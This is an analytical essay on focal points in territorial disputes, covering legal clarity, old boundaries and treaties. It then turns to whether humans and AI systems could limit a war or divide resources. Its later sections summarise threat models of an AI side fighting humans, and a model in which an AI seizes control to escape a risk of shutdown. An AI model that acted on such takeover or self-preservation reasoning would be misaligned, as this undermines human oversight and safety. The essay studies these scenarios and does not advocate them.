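A boundary treaty or a colonial decree can also become a focal point in a dispute that has already started. In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) examine territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000. They argue that a legal focal point arises when the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. If treaties conflict or the law is vague, each side can expect the other to stand by its own interpretation.

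Huth and colleagues tested whether clear law helps leaders settle territorial disputes. They examined whether governments negotiated or used force when they wanted to change who held the land, whether they accepted a final settlement, and whether they chose direct talks or a court or arbitrator. The study found strong and consistent support for the idea. Huth and colleagues argue that clear law helps with the distribution problem, the disagreement over who gets how much.

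In most of the experiments, a focal division lost much of its effect when it gave one player noticeably more than the other. Legal focal points are often very unequal, since a court may find that all of a disputed area belongs to one country, so it is surprising that they seem to help at all. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013), in *Bringing Law to the Table*, studied negotiated settlements over the same period and expected the side with the stronger legal claim to push for and receive better terms. This fits the theory of focal points, but it would also happen if the law gave that side more bargaining power.

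Chad's dispute with Libya over the Aouzou Strip shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Libya occupied the strip in 1973 and based its claim on a 1935 agreement between France and Italy that had never come into force. Chad relied on a treaty that France and Libya had signed in 1955. The International Court of Justice ruled for Chad in February 1994 by 16 votes to 1, and Libyan forces left within four months. The ruling gave both governments one clear line, but Libya had also suffered heavy defeats against Chad in 1987 and was trying to escape international isolation, so it had reasons to give way regardless of the ruling.

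A later study by Huth and colleagues, summarised in PoliSciData's *When Law Deters and When It Provokes Force in Territorial Disputes*, found that states with a clear legal advantage were less likely to start using force, but more likely to escalate once a dispute had become militarized. One reason may be that a government that believes it legally owns the land sees compromise as a loss and can more easily justify fighting.

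The lower risk at the start also has a rival explanation. A state with a strong legal claim may already hold the land and so have nothing to gain by attacking. If it does not hold the land, it can hope to win in court. In either case, it could be peaceful without any shared expectation about where the border should go.

*Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes* (McDowell, 2018) offers evidence closer to the idea of coordination. It examines when governments propose taking a dispute to a court or an arbitrator. Clear legal arguments alone did not predict such a proposal, but failed settlement attempts did, and clear law strengthened their effect. The clarity of the law also mattered more than which side it favoured. If law worked only by making one side stronger, the size of that side's legal advantage should have mattered most.

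McDowell describes the legal answer as a kind of default that becomes useful once talks deadlock. This only partly supports Schelling's argument about deadlines. If both governments knew from the start that they would end up with the legal line, they could have agreed on it then and avoided the failed talks. Perhaps each first hopes for something better, or needs to show its public that it tried. A judge's ruling also helps leaders avoid blame, since they can tell voters that the court made the concession.

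The law of the sea allows a better comparison because its clarity has changed over time. In *The Law Behind Dispute Onset*, Yüksel (2024) studied maritime boundary disputes after the Second World War and found strong evidence that they were more likely to begin when treaties and court rulings left several rules that could apply. This ambiguity gave states the opportunity and the incentive to claim too much.

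One source of uncertainty was a disagreement over how to divide the seabed. A 1958 convention favoured the line of equal distance from both coasts, unless the countries agreed otherwise or there were special circumstances. This line is easy to calculate but can produce odd results. West Germany's North Sea coast curves inwards between Denmark and the Netherlands, so equal-distance lines would have left it with a small area. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the rule did not bind West Germany, which had not ratified the convention, and told the countries to negotiate according to equitable principles. Countries could then cite either the convention or the judgment, depending on whether equal distance favoured them.

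Such changes in the law affect many pairs of neighbours at once, most of which had no part in the case. This makes it harder to explain Yüksel's result by saying that friendly neighbours tend to have clear boundaries. Other things changed in the same decades, such as the value of offshore oil and how far out to sea countries could claim rights. A maritime dispute is also much less serious than a war. But this is the closest the statistical work comes to observing what happens when an obvious division becomes less obvious.

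### Too many old lines

Although a single old boundary can make a settlement easier, having several to choose from can make it harder. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, Scott Abramson and David Carter compared areas of Europe by how much their borders had varied in the past. After 1815, territorial claims arose more often and sooner in areas with many historical boundaries. A government that wants more land can search the record for a time when its border, or that of a state it claims to succeed, was more favorable.

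Simple arithmetic shows how this fits with what Carter and Goemans found. Suppose two governments independently choose among *n* equally prominent old lines. They choose the same one with probability 1/*n*, so they always agree if there is one line, half the time if there are two, and a fifth of the time if there are five. When they disagree, their claims overlap half the time and leave a gap the other half. If each government instead picks the line that suits it best, their claims always overlap when there are two or more lines.

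Egypt and Sudan disagree about which of two old boundaries is their border. In 1899 Britain and Egypt set the border at the 22nd parallel, a straight line across the desert. In 1902 a new administrative boundary took account of which groups used the land. It put the Hala'ib Triangle, on the Red Sea coast, under Sudanese administration, and a smaller inland area called Bir Tawil under Egyptian administration. Egypt now insists on the 1899 line and Sudan on the 1902 line, so both claim Hala'ib, which Egypt has controlled since the 1990s.

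Neither country claims Bir Tawil. Egypt would have to rely on the boundary of 1902 to claim it, and Sudan on the boundary of 1899, and either claim would undermine that country's case for Hala'ib. The two governments' claims therefore overlap in one place and leave a gap in another, as happened when Schelling's commanders drew different lines. Their restraint over Bir Tawil suggests that basing a claim on an old line limits what a government can ask for, although the area is so poor that neither country loses much by giving it up.

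Abramson and Carter tested whether repeated fighting over places where borders often moved, rather than the old boundaries themselves, led to later claims. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that militarized disputes did not account for the link between old boundaries and later claims. The pattern also remained when they left out the past borders of states that still existed after 1815, so it is not simply a matter of surviving states claiming their former land.

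### Claims that stop at a line

Kenneth Schultz and Hein Goemans argued in *Aims, Claims, and the Bargaining Model of War* (2019) that real territorial claims are usually limited, whereas the bargaining model assumes that each side always wants more territory. They also argued that claims depend only weakly on relative power, so a state that grows stronger does not automatically claim more of its neighbour's land.

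In the model, a state with a limited claim may have no reason to fight, however strong it becomes. Suppose that A and B each hold half of a territory worth 1, that B's chance of winning a war has risen to 0.7, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If B wants as much land as possible, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war over the whole territory, so it would rather fight than keep its half. Now suppose B wants only a strip worth 0.05, which would take it up to an old boundary, and that any war would be over the strip alone. Even if B were certain to win, it would gain 0.05 and lose 0.1, so fighting would leave it worse off.

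Old boundaries are one plausible reason for such limits. Like Schelling's army advancing to a river, a government that asks for land only up to a former border can hope its neighbour will believe the demands end there. But a claim may also be small because the government wants a particular port or oilfield, or because the people it regards as its own live in a small area.

A claim that follows a known line can still be very large and pursued violently. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four regions of Ukraine, and it claimed them up to their administrative boundaries although its army controlled only part of the land. The boundaries made the claim definite but no more acceptable to Ukraine. *Borders and Long-Term Change in International Order* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that Russia's conquests have cast doubt on the ban on taking territory by force, but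 that states still define their territory by precise lines and rely on technical experts to locate them. If so, future disputes will continue to involve exact boundaries even if governments become more willing to move them by force.

### Do old lines cause peace?

Researchers cannot assign borders at random, and the most obvious concern is that friendly neighbours agree on an old boundary but would have lived in peace with almost any border. In an invented example, 50 borders lie between friendly neighbours and 50 between hostile ones, and the choice of line has no effect on disputes. One in ten of the friendly pairs has a dispute, compared with four in ten of the hostile pairs.

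| | Borders on old lines | Borders on new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly neighbours | 40 | 10 |
| Hostile neighbours | 20 | 30 |
| Expected disputes | 12 | 13 |
| Share of borders in dispute | 20% | 32.5% |

Old lines may look safer only because friendly neighbours are more likely to use them. Good relations could also make remaining disputes less violent, so this explanation could account for both differences that Carter and Goemans found. They included borders created by partition and force, where relations were often bad, which makes it less likely that all their old lines lay between friendly neighbours. To rule the explanation out, one would have to compare old and new lines between neighbours that were equally hostile beforehand.

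Another possibility is that old lines are better borders because people have organised their lives around them. Roads lead to the provincial capital, courts serve one side of the boundary, and businesses know which officials to deal with. A new border can separate a town from its market. Carter and Goemans (2018), in *International Trade and Coordination*, found that new borders with an institutional history barely disrupted economic networks or even restored them, while new borders without one disrupted them badly.

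This supports the view that an old line does more than help each government guess what the other will accept. Trade could also reduce conflict by itself, because the prospect of losing it makes war more costly and so widens the bargaining range. The causation may also run the other way, because borders that follow old lines have fewer disputes, and disputes discourage trade and investment.

Identity could have a similar effect. In *Built on Borders*, Simmons and Goemans (2021) describe an international order in which borders help create group identities. People who have lived in the same province for generations may come to see themselves as one group, and would resent a border that divided them. They would then value the old boundary more than a line a few miles away, much as players in the experiments may like an equal split for its own sake.

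Abramson and Carter's results help separate these explanations. The boundaries of vanished states still attracted claims, although most of the courts and tax offices that once gave them meaning had presumably gone. Old lines therefore seem to matter partly because leaders and their audiences can point to them. However, this evidence shows only that old lines encourage claims, not that a remembered line with no working institutions behind it would keep the peace as well as a provincial boundary still in daily use.

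Clear law may also deter war through the threat of punishment. If a treaty plainly gives a town to one country, other governments can more easily agree to punish a neighbour that seizes it. The neighbour might then hold back for fear of sanctions, even if it did not expect anyone to settle on the legal line for its own sake. This effect is difficult to separate from that of a focal point, because the outside governments also need an obvious line to agree on who broke the rules.

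Investors seem to treat clear law as a sign that a dispute will stay peaceful. Territorial disputes normally deter foreign investment, but Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019) argue in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment* that companies have reason to invest more, even before a settlement, when features such as a legal focal point suggest that peace is likely. Companies lose money if they are wrong, so their behaviour is useful evidence of what informed outsiders expect, though it does not show why they expect it.

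Treaties raise the same problem of cause and effect. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* reports that, in Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones's study of 141 pairs of states, conflict was much less likely after a treaty had resolved a territorial dispute. A treaty gives both sides a line they have publicly accepted, but governments also tend to sign treaties when they have already decided to stop fighting. Broader treaties, in which countries promise to respect each other's borders, are associated with fewer new territorial claims but have had little effect on whether existing claims turn violent. This suggests that a general promise helps less once two governments disagree about where the border is.

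In *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* (2014), Carter and Goemans wrote that the field had barely begun to identify how borders produce disputes and how those disputes escalate. The evidence that states reuse old lines, and that such borders are more peaceful, is stronger than the evidence that shared expectations are the reason.

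## Why humans and AI systems might lack an obvious division

Governments in a border dispute usually have old boundaries, treaties or rivers to appeal to, even if they disagree about which to use. Humans and AI systems have never drawn a border or settled a war with each other. In an article published online in July 2025, Goldstein argues mainly that this would make it unusually hard for humans and AI systems already at war to agree on limits to the fighting. He also suggests, much more briefly, that they might find no stable way to divide resources.

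The main claim assumes that some future AI systems will be able to fight humans and will have reasons to. It also assumes that both sides would do better in a limited war than in a total one, but that each will hold back only if it expects the other to. On this view, enemies form that expectation with the help of focal points, which usually depend on some similarity between them. Humans and AI systems may be too different to share many focal points.

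### Which AI systems the argument covers

Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can reason strategically, which means predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. He expects the goals to conflict because developers shape them through training instead of writing them directly, and the result may differ from what the developers wanted. Almost any goal is also easier to pursue with more resources and freedom, which humans may not want to give up.

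The limit on power matters most for the argument. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would need to bargain with people no more than people need to bargain with ants. Goldstein focuses on the wide range between, where an AI could launch cyberattacks or drone attacks but could not be sure of winning without heavy losses.

One objection is that "AI" may never act as a single party. A deal needs someone who can accept it and make others keep it, and AI systems may have different owners and goals. Goldstein replies that they could organise gradually, first through strikes against the companies that use them, then through shared funds, police forces and taxes. They could also, he says, fight without a government, as ethnic groups do in civil wars. He thinks the analysis applies equally to one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or an alliance of different systems.

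Disunity makes a single war between humans and AI systems less likely, but it would also make such a war harder to limit, because many groups would have to respect the limit. If the AI side consisted of ten independent groups and each kept to a limit with probability 0.9, all ten would do so only about 35 per cent of the time. Copies of one model might behave more alike, which would make them more predictable as a group. The human side would have the same difficulty, since it would have to restrain many governments and companies.

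### Thresholds in a limited war

Goldstein takes his account of restraint from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from the book. Schelling argued that enemies in a limited war bargain over how they fight as well as who wins. They bargain mostly through their actions, so they need thresholds that both sides can recognise, and each side must be able to see that the other has not crossed them.

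His main example was the Korean War. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and it did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb the port of Pusan or attack American bases in Japan. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. The Yalu was distinctive both as a river and as a national boundary. The rule against nuclear weapons was as simple as "no gas" had been in the Second World War.

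A threshold can also grow stronger with time. In 1964 President Johnson pointed out that no country had used a nuclear weapon against another for nineteen years, and Schelling thought those nineteen years were part of the reason for restraint. Two years earlier, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed limiting even nuclear war by aiming at military forces rather than cities, which would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to spare American cities too.

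A threshold can survive some breaches if both sides overlook them. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans in Korea, and the American government knew but kept the secret for decades. According to Lawfare, Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* argues that both governments did this because they wanted to control escalation. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) likewise presents secrecy as a way for enemies to sustain limits. This complicates Schelling's account, because the limit that held in Korea was partly on what the two governments would admit. Cyberattacks are often easy to deny, so humans and AI systems might have many chances to overlook a breach, but each would have to recognise that the other was staying silent on purpose.

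### When restraint pays

Goldstein uses the stag hunt described earlier to model the choice between limited and total war. The table gives the humans' payoff first and the AI side's second.

| | AI side fights a limited war | AI side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.30 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.30, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Let *q* be the probability that the AI side holds back. If humans hold back too, they get 0.4 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.4*q*. If they fight a total war, they get 0.3 with probability *q* and 0.1 otherwise, an average of 0.1 + 0.2*q*. The two averages are equal when *q* is 0.5, so, as noted earlier, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to show it.

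The figure of 50 per cent comes from Goldstein's illustrative payoffs. If breaking the limits against a restrained enemy were worth 0.38 instead of 0.3, each side would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that the other would hold back. Restraint requires less confidence when total war would be worse for both sides. If total war left each side with only 0.02 instead of 0.1, a little over 17 per cent would be enough, because a side that held back alone would lose almost nothing by doing so.

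Neither side can work out from the payoffs how likely the other is to hold back. A history of restraint or a conspicuous line can make restraint likely enough that each side does better by holding back too. Goldstein expects a first war between humans and AI systems to have neither.

### No civilians, cities or territory

Schelling thought it mattered whether a side could respond in kind when the other broke a limit on fighting. Armies have an interest in keeping prisoners alive, for example, because the enemy holds prisoners too. Goldstein argues that many of these reciprocal limits would be impossible with AI systems. If any AI could join the fighting, there would be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of human civilians. Similarly, an army may spare farms and homes because it fears for those on its own side, but an AI may have no farms or homes to protect.

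Geography would also help less. Distance normally weakens an attacker, which helps keep the peace between countries on different continents, but it would do little to separate humans from an enemy that runs on computers around the world. Some of those computers may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. The usual distinctions between weapons might not apply either. Biological weapons would not harm AI systems, and Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons might not threaten them any more than other weapons do.

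These examples combine two problems. The sides may have no recognisable line at which to stop, and one side may have nothing to fear from crossing a line. Suppose the AI side would get 0.5, rather than 0.3, from fighting a total war against restrained humans, because humans have no comparable AI targets to threaten. Total war is then better for the AI side whatever humans do, since it gets 0.5 rather than 0.4 if humans are restrained, and 0.1 rather than nothing if they are not. Humans can see this, so they fight a total war too, and each side gets 0.1. Even an obvious threshold would not help, because the AI side would gain by crossing it. This is a commitment problem, and the lack of AI civilians is better evidence for it than for a missing focal point.

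The historical limits were also less symmetrical than Goldstein's argument requires. In Korea, one side spared Chinese territory and the other spared Pusan and the bases in Japan. An AI side could spare cities as long as humans spared data centres, power stations and chip factories. AI systems with only human-level power would probably need all of these, and a nuclear explosion would destroy a data centre just as it would a block of flats. If much of the AI side's hardware were in cities, both sides would have a reason to accept a simple rule against attacking any city.

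A trade between unlike targets is harder to recognise than a trade between like ones. If an attack destroys one data centre, it is not obvious which replies would count as equal and which as escalation. The Vietnam War suggests what can happen when the two sides lack matching targets. The United States bombed North Vietnam, which could not bomb American territory in return. But the United States did not use nuclear weapons there, so one limit held even though North Vietnam could not respond in kind.

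The speed of AI systems could make the problem worse. Schelling warned that once enemies break one set of rules, they may not find another in time to stop the war from spreading. He thought each side in a nuclear war might have only a brief moment to decide whether the other was still observing limits. An AI that acted within seconds could leave human leaders even less time.

None of this explains why a war would begin, and expecting a total war might even help to prevent one. If each side expects 0.4 from a limited war, both will accept any division that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6. If each expects only 0.1 from a total war, the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9. Schelling noticed during the Cold War that a government might refuse to discuss limits because an enemy who thought the war could stay small would be more willing to fight. The lack of thresholds could therefore make wars between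 humans and AI systems rarer but much more destructive.

### Dividing computing power, energy and land

Goldstein's second claim is closer to the problem of the two commanders and the river. He writes that if AI systems control no particular territory, there may be no obvious stable arrangement in which each side holds its own resources. He makes the point in passing while proposing remedies, and does not say which resources he means.

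Computing power and electricity are likely objects of dispute between humans and AI systems, since AI systems run on both. National borders are little help in dividing them, because the chips and power stations are in countries that humans already govern, and one AI can run in several countries at once.

Population is no better a guide, because AI systems can copy themselves. Suppose every person and every running copy gets an equal share. With 8 billion people and 1 billion copies, the AI side gets a ninth. It can raise its share to a half by making 7 billion more copies, and to nine tenths by reaching 72 billion. Like letting each army keep what it held in the Himalayas, this rule would reward a side for expanding before the settlement. The parties would also have to agree whether to count models, running copies or something else.

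Humans and AI systems would value computing power and farmland differently. An equal split of each would be easy to think of, but both sides might prefer a deal in which humans kept most of the land and AI systems had more of the chips, and no particular fraction stands out for such a trade. Keeping the status quo would raise Nehru's question again, because one side could define it by who owns the chips and the other by who runs on them.

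Some disputes would concern power itself, such as Goldstein's example of whether AI systems may improve themselves. Humans might want to forbid self-improvement, but a compromise that allowed some of it would also allow some shift in power. Accepting an off-switch would also shift power, because it would weaken the AI side. In both cases the simplest rules are at the extremes. "No self-improvement" and "no restrictions" are both as clear as "no gas," but each may be worse than war for one of the parties. To set a limit in between, the two sides would have to agree on a measure of capability and a particular number. The obvious divisions may therefore lie outside the bargaining range, while those inside it look much alike.

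### Could property law settle it?

Property law is a possible focal division that Goldstein does not consider. It already assigns an owner to nearly every chip, power station and piece of land. Like an old provincial boundary, it is familiar, detailed and backed by working institutions, and AI systems trained on human writing would know it well.

Under present law, however, AI systems own nothing. If each side expects 0.4 from a war, a division that gives one side nothing is far outside the bargaining range, even if it is obvious. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that current law would leave humans and AI systems in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other. They propose giving AI systems some of the basic private-law rights that corporations have.

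If AI systems owned property, they might have reasons to respect everyone else's. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that the need to coordinate on stable property rights makes violent seizure unattractive even when it would be easy, because anyone who helps make seizure normal may be the next victim. Assadi also argues in an interview, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that AI systems that came to rely on the property system would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans.

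The argument depends on whether an attack on human property would make AI systems feel less secure about their own. They might enforce strict property law among themselves but exclude humans from it, since the difference between a human and an AI is an obvious line. European settlers in North America took land from Native Americans while continuing to enforce property rights among themselves. Assadi's reply is more convincing if AI systems differ greatly in ability, because the weaker ones could fear that the stronger would exclude them next. Property law is therefore a candidate for a focal division between humans and AI systems, but only once AI systems have property of their own to lose.

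### If the parties can talk and calculate

Goldstein's parties might negotiate, and AI systems could examine far more possible deals than a human diplomat could. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that intelligence would be enough. It compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis and argues that even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, they would have had no guarantee of avoiding war.

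In its main example, one party offers a division of some territory, and war follows if the other refuses. The second party may have committed to refusing any offer below its standard of fairness. Suppose it expects 0.4 from a war, receives an offer of 0.42 and insists on 0.5. Refusing leaves it 0.02 worse off, and leaves the party that made the offer 0.18 worse off if that party also expects 0.4 from a war.

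Such a standard can still make sense as a general policy. A party that accepts anything better than war gets 0.42 from everyone who knows this, while a party that insists on 0.5 gets 0.5 when others know about its standard and meet it, and 0.4 when they do not. The stricter policy is better on average if more than one in five of the other parties meet the standard. An AI might also acquire a standard without choosing it, by imitating people who reject unfair offers or through training that rewards systems for being hard to exploit.

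The parties may also begin with different assumptions about each other. One may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff, and there may be no uniquely reasonable starting belief that both should adopt. In AI systems, these beliefs could depend on the opponents they met in training or even on the random numbers used to set up a network before training. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects such mismatches mainly between systems built separately by different developers. Copies of one model would be less likely to have them. Humans and AI systems form their expectations in very different ways, but experiments can test how much those expectations differ.

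AI systems may also be able to make commitments that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a program to bargain for them. The programs can respond to each other. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Alice and Bob could be bargaining over computing power, payment for an AI's work or the rules for a new AI that the two will train together.

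The risk comes from what Alice and Bob do before they know each other's programs. Each can commit to part of a program early, wait and think, or find out what the other has already committed to. Alice may prefer not to find out, because if she cannot see Bob's commitments, he cannot use them to push her into a concession and has less reason to make them. But Bob can reason the same way. If Alice then commits to demanding at least 50 per cent and Bob commits to demanding 70, both carry out their plans for a failed negotiation, which may mean war.

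The possibility of committing before talks begin supports Schelling's argument about explicit bargaining better than a fixed deadline does. Alice and Bob can talk as much as they like, but they may have already fixed their demands. An obvious division would help them when they choose those demands, because each could commit to half without seeing the other's program.

The post assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and it does not claim that the agents will reach any particular equilibrium. Incompatible commitments also need not lead to war. A commenter on the post proposed that each side should destroy only part of the other's share, with a penalty that grows with its own shortfall. If both sides insisted on 51 per cent, each would finish with 47, more than the 40 they would expect from the war in the earlier examples.

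The model also describes AI systems bargaining with each other. Human governments would find it harder to make commitments that an AI could verify, so an AI might commit first and leave humans to accept its terms or fight. In the example with a range from 0.4 to 0.6, humans would accept slightly more than 0.4. War is less likely when only one side commits than when both do, but the slower side gets the worst terms it will accept.

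### An AI that does not need to bargain

As AI systems become stronger, how to divide things matters less. If an AI were certain to win a war that would destroy only 2% of the pie, it would accept no less than 98%, so the two sides could disagree only about the remaining 2%.

An AI might also fight for security rather than for a larger share. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that is certain to succeed if it seizes control but suffers a one-time loss by doing so. In one example, humans shut the AI down with a probability of 1 per cent in each period, and the AI values each period 1 per cent less than the one before. If it earns 1 per period, cooperation is worth about 50 to it and control is worth 99 minus the loss. It therefore seizes control unless the loss is more than about 49.

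The conflict in Saklakov's model is a commitment problem. A focal division would not prevent it, because the AI is not asking for a particular share. If humans could guarantee never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100 to the AI, and it would have no reason to seize control, even if it would lose nothing by doing so.

Goldstein sets such powerful systems aside, but he expects AI capabilities to grow, perhaps in sudden jumps. His argument about focal points might therefore apply to AI systems for only a short time.

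### Peace on worse terms

Even if the parties agree on a division and avoid war, humans may be worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. Humans could lose a great deal from such a failure, so they might accept terms they would once have considered terrible.

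In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had the whole unit but used it less productively. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, a quarter of the unit leaves people as well off as before. An AI that does not care about people will give up resources only if it needs the work and institutions that humans provide, or if humans could damage it should talks fail. The most it will leave to humans is the sum of what it would lose without that work and those institutions and what it would lose from the damage, each measured as a fraction of what it could produce.

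| Output the AI would lose without human help | Output humans could destroy if talks failed | Most the AI would leave to humans | Can humans be as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No |

These figures assume that people need only a small share to go on supplying what the AI uses. In the third row, suppose that humans would lose two fifths of their former welfare in a conflict. They would accept any share above about 0.12, and the AI would accept any human share below 0.15. A peaceful bargain is therefore possible, but even the best deal for humans would leave them with only about 70 per cent of the welfare they had before AI. Their old standard of living might be the obvious thing for them to insist on, but doing so would lead to conflict.

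A focal division could help humans get 0.15 rather than 0.12, but not 0.25, because 0.25 is above the upper limit, which does not depend on how the parties choose among acceptable deals. A high upper limit also does not guarantee humans a large share, since an AI that depends entirely on humans but bargains very effectively may pay them only enough to keep them working.

Mohseni considers several ways people might do better. Competing AI systems could bid against each other for human help, but none would offer more than the help was worth. Laws could protect people after they had lost their leverage, but only if something still enforced those laws. The enforcer would be another AI or a constraint built into the AI, so people would depend on how well designers had aligned the relevant system with human interests. An AI that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave people with what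 they had. Mohseni accepts this, but expects an AI with open-ended goals to want the land, energy and materials that people use.

The pessimistic conclusion also requires that AI systems depend less on humans and become harder for humans to hurt as they grow more capable. Mohseni assumes both and does not derive them from the model. If new kinds of work that only people could do kept appearing, AI systems might still need people, and a deal that left people better off than before would remain possible.

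## What present AI systems find obvious

Researchers can't yet test whether an AI at war with humans would see the same stopping places that people do, but they can ask present AI systems to match someone else's choice and compare their answers with people's. Most of these experiments use large language models, which learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of human writing and may have picked up many human focal points from it. If so, Goldstein's claim that humans and AI systems are too different to share many focal points would be weaker for these models.

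Computer scientists studied this question long before language models existed. In 1988 Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied how artificial agents could cooperate without communicating. In 2000 Sarit Kraus, Rosenschein and Maier Fenster described four properties that make an option stand out: being the only one with some feature, being the only one without it, being in the centre, and being the largest or smallest. In 2011 Inon Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein used focal points to help a program learn which options people would choose. The designers of these programs had to decide which properties made an option stand out, whereas a language model has to identify them itself.

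### Measuring agreement

Kraus also worked on the largest test so far. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for an experiment published in 2010. Each question offers a short list of options, such as five times of the week. The player chooses one option in the "pick" version and tries to name what a partner would choose in the "guess" version. In the "coordinate" version, both players earn points only if they choose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in varying orders.

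The researchers compared groups with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is:

sum over all options of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1), divided by *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, two Friday lunchtime, one Monday morning and one Wednesday evening. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised score of 1.78. On this scale, random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement among five options scores 5.

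The index measures agreement within a group. If ten models all chose Friday lunchtime, they would score a perfect 5, yet a model paired with one of these ten people would match only a fifth of the time.

### Saturday night, Florida and the only prime number

When players only had to pick, the models agreed with each other much more than people did. People scored little better than chance, presumably because each chose what they liked. When players had to coordinate, people improved and the models lost most of their advantage. A mixed group of seven models from three developers did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

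Part of the Nottingham gap arose because different models agreed on different answers. Most of the gap disappears among models of one family. The table gives average scores in the coordinate version, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt about local culture.

| | People | Llama models, plain | Qwen models, plain | Llama models, culture | Qwen models, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
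| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

On one question, people who had to coordinate on a time of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On another, people could choose to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Most chose money, but the models most often chose chocolate. Aharon and colleagues also sorted the answers by the four properties from 2000. On the Nottingham questions, people used most of these properties, but GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, relied heavily on central options.

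More reasoning did not help. When GPT-oss-120B was set to a higher reasoning effort, it often argued at length and concluded that it should choose the first option on the list, which is a poor rule when the order is random. Sometimes the models found a clue that few people would notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

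A prompt about culture worked better than more reasoning. It told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and asked it to choose what a person from there would like. With this prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5 on that question. But the prompt did not always help. GPT-oss-120B at high effort often moved from one obscure clue to another and chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

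A good score can mislead, as one question shows. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida by a wide margin. The models scored poorly until they were prompted to choose the option most unlike the others. They then almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86, close to people's 2.88. But a model that chose Ontario would not have matched anyone who chose Florida.

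The same study also used maps, which are closer to border disputes. A model was given a terrain map and a missing hiker's last known position, and had to predict where searchers had found the hiker. Advice to look for landmarks such as trail junctions and streams reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases where the hiker was found near a landmark. Over all 65 cases, the best such prompt improved the prediction by only 11 metres. The task tests knowledge of how lost people move more than coordination, since a hiker may follow a stream without thinking about the searchers.

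### Would a model match a person?

Aharon and colleagues pooled recorded human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B to see how well people and models might coordinate. With the plain prompt, the pooled group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

A rough calculation shows that the mixed pairs in Nottingham did about as well as chance at best. If half the group are people and half are models, a quarter of all pairs are two people, a quarter are two models, and half are mixed. People alone scored 2.18, and the pooled group scored about 1.31. If the models matched each other only as often as chance, the mixed pairs scored about 1.03, which is roughly chance. If the models matched each other more often than that, the mixed pairs did even worse.

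However, the plain prompt described the partner as another language model, so the models had no reason to aim for a human answer. The culture prompt described a human partner, and with it the loss shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The models could evidently predict human expectations better than their answers to the plain prompt suggested, but they still fell short on the Nottingham questions.

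*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from open-ended questions, which asked 301 Americans and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. When both partners would win by giving the same answer, two people matched 31 per cent of the time, two different models 53 per cent, and two copies of one model 72 per cent.

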